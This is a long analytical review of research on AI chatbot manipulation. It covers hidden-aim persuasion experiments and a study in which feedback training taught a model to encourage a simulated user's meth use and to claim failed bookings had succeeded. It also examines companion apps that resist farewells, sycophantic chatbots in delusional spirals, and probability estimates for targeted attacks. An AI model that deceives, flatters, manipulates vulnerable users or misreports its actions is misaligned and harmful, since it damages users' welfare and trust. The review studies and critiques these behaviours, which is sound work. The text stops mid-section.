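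For at least five exchanges, a chatbot with a hidden goal argued for one option. One version was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts, while the other was told to use particular manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. A control group turned over cards with short arguments or reviews, which also favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants could back their opinion with money. In policy, they could donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, and in health they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. These percentages follow from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues report:

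| | Cards | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed sides, among those who started out opposed** | | | |
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Put up money** | | | |
| Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had its largest effect in finance, followed by policy and then health. It clearly changed what people did with money only in finance. Even there, British and American participants could lose no more than half of a £1 or $1 stake. They were also backing the plan they had chosen, so the stake measures confidence in the plan more than willingness to accept a bad one.

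Some of the difference between domains comes from the cards. Among people who already leaned toward the promoted option, the finance cards greatly strengthened the preference of 17%, while the health cards did so for 58%, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews by ordinary users. The chatbot with tactics strengthened the preference of 49% in finance and 59% in health. On that measure, the chatbot did slightly better in health, and finance looks more susceptible only because its cards were so weak. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training made it cautious about health.

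The control is also a problem, because this study compared a chatbot with cards, whereas Sabour's team compared a manipulative chatbot with an honest one. Conversation persuades people better than a short text even without manipulation, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions. An honest chatbot arguing openly for the risky fund might have done just as well.

Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their opinion. These comparisons pooled everyone in a country, including people who saw only cards, not a chatbot, so they show that Indians responded differently to the tasks but not whether a chatbot can manipulate them more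 easily.

The policy experiments also tested whether more manipulation brought more success. Another AI model searched the chatbot's replies for eight manipulative tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. In finance and health, where the team did not count tactics, the version told to use them did better on some measures of belief but on none of behaviour.

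Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that vilified opponents or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. The chatbot chose when to use each tactic, so it may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The model that counted tactics was also unreliable in borderline cases, where it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time. Even so, appeals to fear and guilt are the tactics most like an attack on individual emotional triggers, and these results give no evidence that such appeals helped.

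### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

People in those experiments worked on problems the researchers had set. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) instead let 1,035 British and American participants pick a question they could imagine asking a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. GPT-4o then advised them for five to ten turns. In some groups, the researchers gave it a harmful hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on it. In others the hidden aim was benign, and two control groups had none. Some versions of the chatbot also used a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

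Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The net change was *d* = 0.15, or about 3 points, and the typical participant hardly moved. Individual ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but this figure includes the control groups and counts rises and falls alike, whereas they cancel out in the net change.

The direction of the change is a better measure of manipulation. When the chatbot had a harmful aim, the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief were about twice as high (an odds ratio of 2.01). Shen and colleagues don't state exactly which participants they used for comparison. If 30% of the comparison group moved toward the harmful belief, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that about 46% of those who talked to the harmful chatbot did.

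Some of the beliefs they classed as harmful are mild, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". Many people could reasonably accept that, and agreeing with it is very different from giving up one's friends for a chatbot.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript of each conversation and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The models were poor at telling who would be swayed. Their predicted changes correlated between 0.38 and 0.46 with the real ones, and the best model's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Part of this modest success may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Adding the participant's personality profile clearly helped only one of the four models.

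Software designed to detect manipulation did even worse. The output of most detectors the team tried had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. This agrees with the DeepMind result, in that text can look manipulative without having much effect, or look bland and still influence people.

### Emotional wording and a distressing picture

Slanted advice is part of the fear, but the main concern is emotional cues. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, tested two such cues on 344 people in the European Union and Britain who had given to charity before. A GPT-4o chatbot spent three minutes asking each of them to support an invented wildlife charity, in either optimistic or pessimistic language. Before the chat, some participants saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear with two cubs, in either a peaceful or an alarming scene, while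 a control group saw no picture. After the chat, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

People who talked with the optimistic chatbot gave €5.42 on average, and those who talked with the pessimistic one gave €4.82. The difference was not statistically significant, although an experiment this size could easily miss an effect smaller than about *d* = 0.3. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, so a chatbot can apparently gain trust without getting people to give much more.

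People who saw no picture gave the most, and those who saw the distressing one gave the least. On average, people who saw either picture gave about €1 less than those who saw none. When participants divided a second €10 between this charity and their own favourite, neither the wording nor the picture made a detectable difference.

Genç and colleagues call the pictures "visual primes", but the pictures were in plain view and obviously concerned the charity's work, so the experiment tested an open emotional appeal rather than behavioural priming. The pictures were strong enough, since a separate group of 50 people rated the distressing one 1.65 out of 9 for pleasantness and the peaceful one 8.79. Participants may have recognized a fundraising trick and resisted it, but the experiment didn't test this.

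It also provides little evidence about sustained pressure. In an early trial, people complained that the chatbot kept asking for money and seemed pushy, so the team softened the chatbot's approach and shortened the conversation from five minutes to three.

### A claim that the effects last a week

Most of these experiments measured people immediately after the conversation. An exception is *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., October 2026), which reports effects that were still present a week later. The 120 participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Each completed 12 tasks in which an AI's advice either was neutral or relied on authority, emotional urgency, popular opinion or moral duty.

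The main result is a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency and 0.22 for neutral advice. These apparently large differences are hard to interpret because the index combines how often people followed the advice with a measure of trust and with emotion that software detected in their written comments. The paper doesn't give the weights or report how often people followed the advice. The formula also raises the score when the trust measure falls, so someone who grew suspicious of the AI could count as more vulnerable to it.

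The statistics are inconsistent as well. The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.41, meaning that the type of message accounted for 41% of the relevant variation in the index. This number can be recalculated from the test result that the paper gives, *F*(4, 476) = 28.41:

partial eta squared = (28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) ≈ 0.19

That is less than half the reported figure. The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the intensity of manipulation and the index.

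The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker still. A second index, for persistence after a week, was 0.61 for authority and 0.57 for emotional urgency, but it was 0.32 even for neutral advice, which contained no manipulation whose effect could persist. Each participant also saw several kinds of message in one 40-minute session. To separate their effects a week later, the researchers would have had to return to each task individually, and they don't describe doing so. They also don't report how many people came back. The paper is too unreliable to show that the effect of emotional pressure from a chatbot lasts, and no other experiment here measured people again after the session.

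### Whether people notice

Few people seem to realize that a chatbot has a hidden aim. After conversations about purchases, 87% of those who had talked with Sabour's hidden-aim chatbot described it as helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. For the chatbot with the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. Among people who had discussed emotional problems, the figures were 8% without the list and 10% with it. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. The groups are too small to be sure, but in conversations about purchases, the tactics may have made people more suspicious of the chatbot without making it more effective.

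The DeepMind results support the same conclusion. Participants in the finance experiments rated the manipulative chatbot 3.5 on a five-point scale for balance and 3.8 for putting their interests first, although it was secretly promoting one fund.

People are better at noticing manipulation when asked to look for it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same question and asked whether either felt manipulative. On average, participants spotted about 7.5 of 11 kinds of manipulation. (The paper also gives an overall rate of 82.9%, which doesn't match its figures for the separate kinds.) Of the 34, 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery.

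Participants had a neutral reply for comparison, which made this task easier than spotting manipulation in an ordinary conversation. A few recognized a manipulative reply but still preferred it because it was comforting or convenient. Flattery was among the tactics people missed most often, and Sabour's chatbot also relied mostly on being pleasant. A chatbot that avoids obvious pressure may therefore be more likely to go unnoticed than one that tries to frighten people or make them feel guilty.

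### What carries over to the feared attack

These experiments mainly test whether a chatbot with a hidden aim can change a person's beliefs or stated choices, and several features of their design make that easier than it would be outside the experiments. None of the chatbots searched for a personal trigger or tried to get anyone to do something grave.

Low stakes are probably the largest source of overestimation. Changing a rating on a screen has no consequences, and in the DeepMind experiments the effect shrank quickly when a choice involved even a little money. In finance, the chatbot with tactics beat the cards by 30 percentage points at getting people to change sides but by only 10 at getting them to stake money. In policy, the gap fell from 18 points to 3. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of decision, but people would presumably resist a choice that could ruin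 them far more than one that could cost them a dollar.

The experimental conditions also favored the chatbots. They advised on invented products, funds and charities, so participants had no settled opinions about them and could not look up anyone else's. In the DeepMind policy experiments, participants could not leave the browser window to check what they had heard. Outside an experiment, a person can search the web, ask a friend or close the app. The researchers measured most effects within minutes, so some of the change could have faded by the next day.

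Other limits probably lead to underestimates, at least for some people. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness, and Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm. These exclusions were proper, but they removed the people and situations in which manipulation could do the most damage. The chatbots also knew little about the participants. A short personality test can't reveal whom someone is grieving for, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future research.

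Each conversation was also short, and months of contact might build trust that ten turns cannot. But longer contact doesn't guarantee a stronger effect. When Velez and colleagues had an assistant argue covertly for eight weeks, political opinions barely changed.

The age of the models matters less than it might seem. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro with more capable systems, which could probably argue more skilfully and follow a hidden aim more consistently, so in that respect the results are likely underestimates. But newer models might refuse more of these instructions, and skill may not have been the main constraint, since an explicit list of tactics added so little.

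Using paid volunteers could distort the results in either direction. Sabour's participants could earn a bonus for the quality of their conversation, which gave them a reason to engage with a chatbot they might otherwise have ignored. But people who know they are in an experiment may be more alert to tricks.

How much these biases matter depends on the attack. The experiments give fairly good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can influence a choice between unfamiliar options when the person relies on its advice, though the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. They give no good reason to expect that a chatbot could talk a healthy person into violence or self-injury, where the stakes are much higher than in anything the researchers tested. They provide almost no evidence either way about people already in a crisis, because researchers cannot ethically run that experiment.

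## Companion chatbots and systems trained on users' approval

Researchers gave the chatbots in those experiments a hidden aim, but a company could produce similar behaviour by accident if it trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. The worry is greatest for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner over a long period. Many of their users are lonely, and the companies generally earn more when people keep using the chatbots for longer.

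### How training can find a weakness

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce replies like the ones that scored well. If the score is based on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or a longer session, training favours replies that get those reactions. A reply can earn the same score by helping the user or by playing on a weakness.

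Suppose that users who are tempted to drink again rate a chatbot's advice out of 10. Most give honest advice 8 and encouragement to drink 2. A susceptible 2% give honest advice 5 and encouragement 9. These figures are invented, but they show what the training would favour:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 5 = 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
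| Encouragement for the susceptible only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

The targeted policy scores highest, and it doesn't require certainty about who is susceptible. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, encouragement scores higher on average when 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.6. But targeting raises the overall average by only 0.08 points, which could be too small to detect amid the noise of real training.

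### The experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such a policy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the lowest-scoring sixteenth.

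Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings, usually within a few rounds of training. When simulated users said they badly wanted to drink, gamble or steal, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices that users were considering, and to agree with their political views, however extreme.

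In the first of these settings, the team then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The best-known example is Pedro, a fictional taxi driver with withdrawal symptoms after giving up methamphetamine. Live Science's *Meth is what makes you able to do your job* reported that the chatbot told him he needed a "small hit" to get through the week and keep his job. This differs from the cue-induced craving that addiction researchers study, because Pedro already craved the drug and the chatbot gave him permission and a reason to take it.

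Notes that call a user gullible make the target obvious, so the researchers tried other versions, in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The training can therefore teach a chatbot to target users by any trait that happens to correlate with approval, though the targeting is imperfect.

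The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often did not change. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Live Science ended its article by presenting these remedies as the researchers' recommendations, which misrepresents the finding that they worked only partly.

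The experiment shows that targeting can emerge without anyone intending it, but it is weak evidence about how real people would respond. A language model guessed what a susceptible user would approve of, and no real person read the advice or acted on it. Some settings were also contrived. In the one about risky choices, simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Most conversations were only one or two turns long, and training became unstable when the team tried conversations of up to ten. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviours, so the first model's small size does not explain the result.

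### Approval as a training signal in real products

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then using its predictions as part of the reward for a version of the Meta AI chatbot. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, an increase from about 1 per 1,000 replies to roughly 1.28. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

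Some side effects resemble those in the simulated experiment. The predictor sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained. The chatbot also began saying "bye" for no reason, in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues did not report any targeting of vulnerable users, and most of the change they saw was a more cheerful tone.

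Meta set out to increase use of its social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested each new version against the previous one for a week. The best versions raised the share of days on which people used the characters by up to 8.8%, and the amount of use among active users by up to 19.4%. The main reward came from paid annotators who judged which reply was more engaging. A prediction of whether the user would write again within ten minutes helped select the training examples.

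People may have stayed longer simply because the characters had improved. For instance, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The training also rewarded one reply at a time, so it didn't directly teach the characters to plan a campaign lasting weeks. But replies that each hold a little more attention could still build a habit in some users.

### Keeping people from saying goodbye

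When a user says goodbye, a companion app has a clear opportunity to try to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often users say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

They then audited six popular apps, sending 200 farewells to each. They call these 1,200 farewells "real" in the abstract, but GPT-4o played the users and said goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the behaviour is avoidable. Including Flourish lowers the overall rate to 31%.

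The audit can't show whether the companies wanted these replies. They could have come from training for longer sessions or from users writing clingy characters. Meta's training on heart reactions had the opposite effect, because it rewarded a chatbot for ending conversations. How a chatbot learns to respond to a goodbye may depend heavily on which user reactions the company trains it on.

The paper lists the audit as one of its four experiments. The other three had published plans and randomly assigned people to different replies. In the first of these, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit, and participants could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In the last, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among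 other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
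| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |

(A sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, made up 3%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The abstract's claim that these tactics increase engagement "by up to 14×" sounds dramatic because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. It also hinted at something they could learn only by answering, so a harmless question might have kept them there too, but the experiment didn't include one.

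Curiosity seemed to explain the effect of the hint. Anger was associated with sending more messages but not with staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt did not explain the longer stays or the extra messages, even when the chatbot said that it existed only for the user. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. About 75% of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

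Neediness and pretended restraint made readers much more likely to say they would quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. The hint had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. An app trained on both length of use and lost customers would therefore tend to drop those cruder emotional appeals and keep the hint. As in the DeepMind experiments, the messages closest to an attack on someone's feelings were not the most effective.

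The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked no better after 15 minutes of conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot than after five. This is useful evidence about curiosity, but it can't show how people would respond to a chatbot they had used and trusted for months.

### Conversations with people who became deluded

The most detailed evidence of serious harm comes from the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some users came to believe they had discovered new physics, and others that they had awakened a conscious machine. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

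The team used a language model to label the messages, and its labels agreed with those of human readers 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for example in attaching grand importance to the user's ideas. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up.

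The researchers checked by hand every message the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17%. The paper gives the rate at which they encouraged violence as 33% in one place and 17% in another. The 17% figure may be a mix-up with the rate of discouragement.

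These responses are alarming, whatever led the users to that point. But Moore and colleagues studied people who had come forward because something went wrong, and excluded records without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so they couldn't determine how often such conversations end in delusion or which messages caused it.

The problem also appears in chatbots newer than the model most of these people used. *DelusionEval* (2026) had newer chatbots continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed behaviours linked to them. This tests how a chatbot treats someone who is already in trouble, and gives little evidence about whether it would lead a healthy person there.

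### Lawsuits, and what came first

Several deaths have led to lawsuits. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, claiming that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself because of an intense and abusive relationship with one of its chatbots (Psychiatric Times, 2025). The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions, addiction and suicide.

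OpenAI replied in the Raine case that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts could be largely true, because a chatbot's replies can harm someone who was already in despair.

The number of such cases is weak evidence about cause, because so many people use chatbots. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have recently talked to it about their distress. A real effect could also go unnoticed, since a few dozen extra deaths a year would not show up in a total that large.

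A transcript is better evidence than a count because it shows what the person said first and how the chatbot answered. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who later broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen, told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. The chatbot encouraged a plan he had brought to it. Psychiatric records can reveal cases that never reach a court. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But neither transcripts nor psychiatric records show what would have happened without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not use one, preferably by assigning them at random.

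### Longer studies and the question of addiction

The few randomized trials that lasted for weeks have not found the general harm that the court cases might suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

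In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse.

Surveys can cover more time but have the same difficulty showing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other people. But a breakup or depression could produce the same pattern by making someone withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. The survey also lost 63% of its participants, although the researchers adjusted for this statistically. About a quarter of those who returned (108) had stopped using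 chatbots altogether, which suggests that many people can give them up.

Studies of Replika users have found both comfort and dependence, often in the same people. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), one group of companion users reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Other users described intense loss when the company changed the product.

Psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors argue that researchers are too quick to call people's experiences with robots and chatbots "attachment" or "addiction". Dolan (2026), *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes their review of 12 studies. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when apart. Addiction means losing control over a habit,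 letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite serious harm. The review concluded that the studies did not establish either, although people did form bonds that mattered to them.

The criticism is fair, and it weakens claims that companion chatbots are addictive in the way that drugs are. But the review covers a small and incomplete set of studies, and the records of its original search were lost. Addiction may also occur even though studies haven't shown it. And a chatbot can harm someone who isn't addicted, because a person in crisis may follow one piece of terrible advice from a product they have barely used.

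### Why a long relationship differs from a single cue

Unlike a picture in a feed, a companion chatbot can learn about a user's emotional state, respond to it and try again the next day. Four features of a long relationship could strengthen its influence, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for disclosure by users. When Williams and colleagues made it hard to tell from the first message which simulated users were gameable, their chatbot struggled to identify them in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns. Real people are harder to read than simulated ones, but they tell a companion far more over several months than anyone could in two messages.

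There is less evidence on trust. Someone who has found a companion kind and useful for a year will probably give its advice more weight, but no experiment cited here followed people for that long. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, hidden political persuasion had almost no effect, though users rarely discussed the chosen subject. A chatbot's advice can also change during a long conversation. In tests for Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), companion characters at first discouraged a user from abruptly stopping medication. Two eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the characters' supervision, and one encouraged the user to disregard a doctor's advice.

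Each reply from a chatbot can build on the last, whereas a drug cue that keeps appearing without the drug should lose its effect. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that his theory of physics is right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if the theory is true as if it is false, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 48 to 1, and he is 98% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its replies were not evidence for the theory, and he should still be at 60%.

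*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this process in simulations of people who reason perfectly from the evidence they receive. Even simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could become convinced of something false. They quickly caught a chatbot that flattered them constantly, but had more trouble detecting one that did so less often. The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or mental illness, but not how often real people fall into one, since real people also get bored, change the subject and ask someone else.

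Asking someone else may be the most important protection. If the man also had a friend whose judgment he trusted as much as the chatbot's, and who objected every time the chatbot agreed, he would stay at 60%. Each objection would halve the odds, canceling the chatbot's doubling. A person who talks only to the chatbot loses that correction. It is unclear whether companions cause people to drift away from their friends. The 21-day trial found no such effect, and the results of the year-long survey of Character.AI users could also be explained by people turning to a companion after their friends had gone.

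## One chosen target against a large population

A technique that usually fails can still be very useful to someone who can try it on a million people and doesn't care who responds, and at that scale it can be a public health problem. It is much less useful, and can be nearly useless, to someone who needs one particular person to act, such as an official with a decision to make or an engineer with access to a computer system.

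### What a small effect is worth

Drug cues and craving are linked to later drug use with an odds ratio of 1.31 after correction for publication bias. Suppose that showing people a cue accounted for all of that link, which is a generous assumption, and that the same ratio applied to some harmful act that 1% of people would do anyway. The odds of the act would rise from 0.0101 to 0.0132, which is a risk of about 1.3%. In a million people, the number of cases would rise from 10,000 to about 13,060, or roughly 3,000 more.

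With only one target, the cue makes the difference about once in 330 tries. Even if the target acts, the attacker can't tell whether the cue worked, because 77% of the people who act after seeing it would have acted anyway. In a large population, if reaching each person costs one cent, each additional person who acts because of the cue costs about $3.30, which almost any criminal could afford. An attacker with one target can't improve the odds by reaching more people.

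If a hidden word has no influence on behaviour, showing it to a billion people produces no extra cases. A large campaign with a real effect can be detected by comparing people who saw the cue with similar people who didn't, and 3,000 extra cases on top of 10,000 would stand out. That comparison isn't possible when there is only one target.

Many real attackers fall somewhere in between. A spy may need access to a company's network but not care which of its 200 engineers provides it. If each engineer had an independent 0.5% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least one would be about 63%. But engineers talk to each other. Suppose the spy approaches them one at a time, each approach has a 5% chance of prompting a report, and the first report puts the whole company on guard. The chance of success before that happens is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 9%. (All the probabilities in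 this example are invented.)

### Twenty attempts on the same person

An attacker with one target can try again, which is why the LessWrong author trevor put so much weight on repetition. If each attempt has a 3% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Real attempts on one person are not independent, and the result depends heavily on how they are connected. These scenarios all start with an average chance of 3% on the first attempt, and the figures are illustrative:

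| What happens over the 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 3% chance | 46% |
| The chance falls by a tenth after each failure | 23% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 22% |
| One person in ten has a 30% chance each time, and the rest have none | 10% |
| The chance rises by a tenth after each failure | 84% |
| The chance rises by a tenth, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 35% |

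The second row represents habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps appearing. The third represents suspicion, or a friend or colleague who steps in. The fourth represents differences in how susceptible people are, which reduce the attacker's chance of success the most. Each failure makes it more likely that the target is one of the nine in ten people who will never respond.

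In the fifth row, an AI that learns something from each failure could have an 18% chance of success by the twentieth attempt. In conversation, it could learn from whether the person replies, changes the subject or becomes more open. But these signs are only loosely related to the harmful act, which gives no feedback until it happens. In the DeepMind experiments, for example, chatbots changed many more opinions than decisions about money. An AI that learned to persuade people to agree with it might have learned little about how to get them to act.

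An attacker could get better feedback by practising on other people. A fraud operation with thousands of victims can see which approaches lead to payment and then use those approaches on someone new. This helps only to the extent that the new target resembles the earlier victims, and a cautious official may not resemble them much.

### Three attacks, link by link

The five-step chain makes it easier to see where particular attacks would fail. The probabilities below are guesses, chosen to roughly fit the evidence where there is any. Each applies only if the earlier steps have worked, and the last is how much the attack raises the chance that the person acts.

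| Step | Hidden word shown to an official | Reminders shown to a recovering drinker | Months of contact with a lonely person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what affects the person | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Choose a cue or approach | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Deliver it | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Change an inner state | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Turn that state into the act | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| **Whole attack** | **0.008%** | **1%** | **3%** |

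The attack on the official fails mainly at the second step. The official's views and ambitions are often public, but nobody knows of a word that reliably changes behaviour without being noticed, and none of the 52 independent replications of behavioural priming succeeded. Even if a word did work, its influence would have to last until the decision and survive advice from staff, lawyers and colleagues. The official may also make the decision only once, so the attacker couldn't learn from failed attempts. Even if the last four guesses in that column were all doubled, the attack would succeed only about once in 780 tries.

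The recovering drinker is a more realistic target, because alcohol cues bring on craving and many people tell chatbots about their drinking. The attack is weakest at the last step, from craving to drinking. In the Wisconsin study of people who had recently stopped drinking, 7.7% of days contained a lapse. An odds ratio of 1.31 would raise that to about 9.9%, or two extra lapses per 100 people who saw the cue that day. In the table, half of those who see the cue feel a craving and 4% of that half drink because of it, which gives the same result.

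That would cause about 1,000 extra lapses in a day among 100,000 people in recovery, but an attacker could not rely on it to make one particular person drink on a chosen evening. These people already pass bars and see advertisements, so another reminder may cause fewer lapses than calculated. An attacker who wanted something else, such as a signature or a password, would also have no control over what the person did after the first drink.

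Delivery is hardest in the attack on a lonely person, because a stranger has to keep the target replying for months, and most people won't. But if the target is already answering eagerly, delivery might have an 80% chance of working instead of 20%, and the whole attack would then succeed about 12% of the time. The last step is easier than in the other two cases, because the victim thinks they are helping a partner or making a good investment, so they don't need an urge strong enough to overcome their judgment.

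### What romance fraud shows

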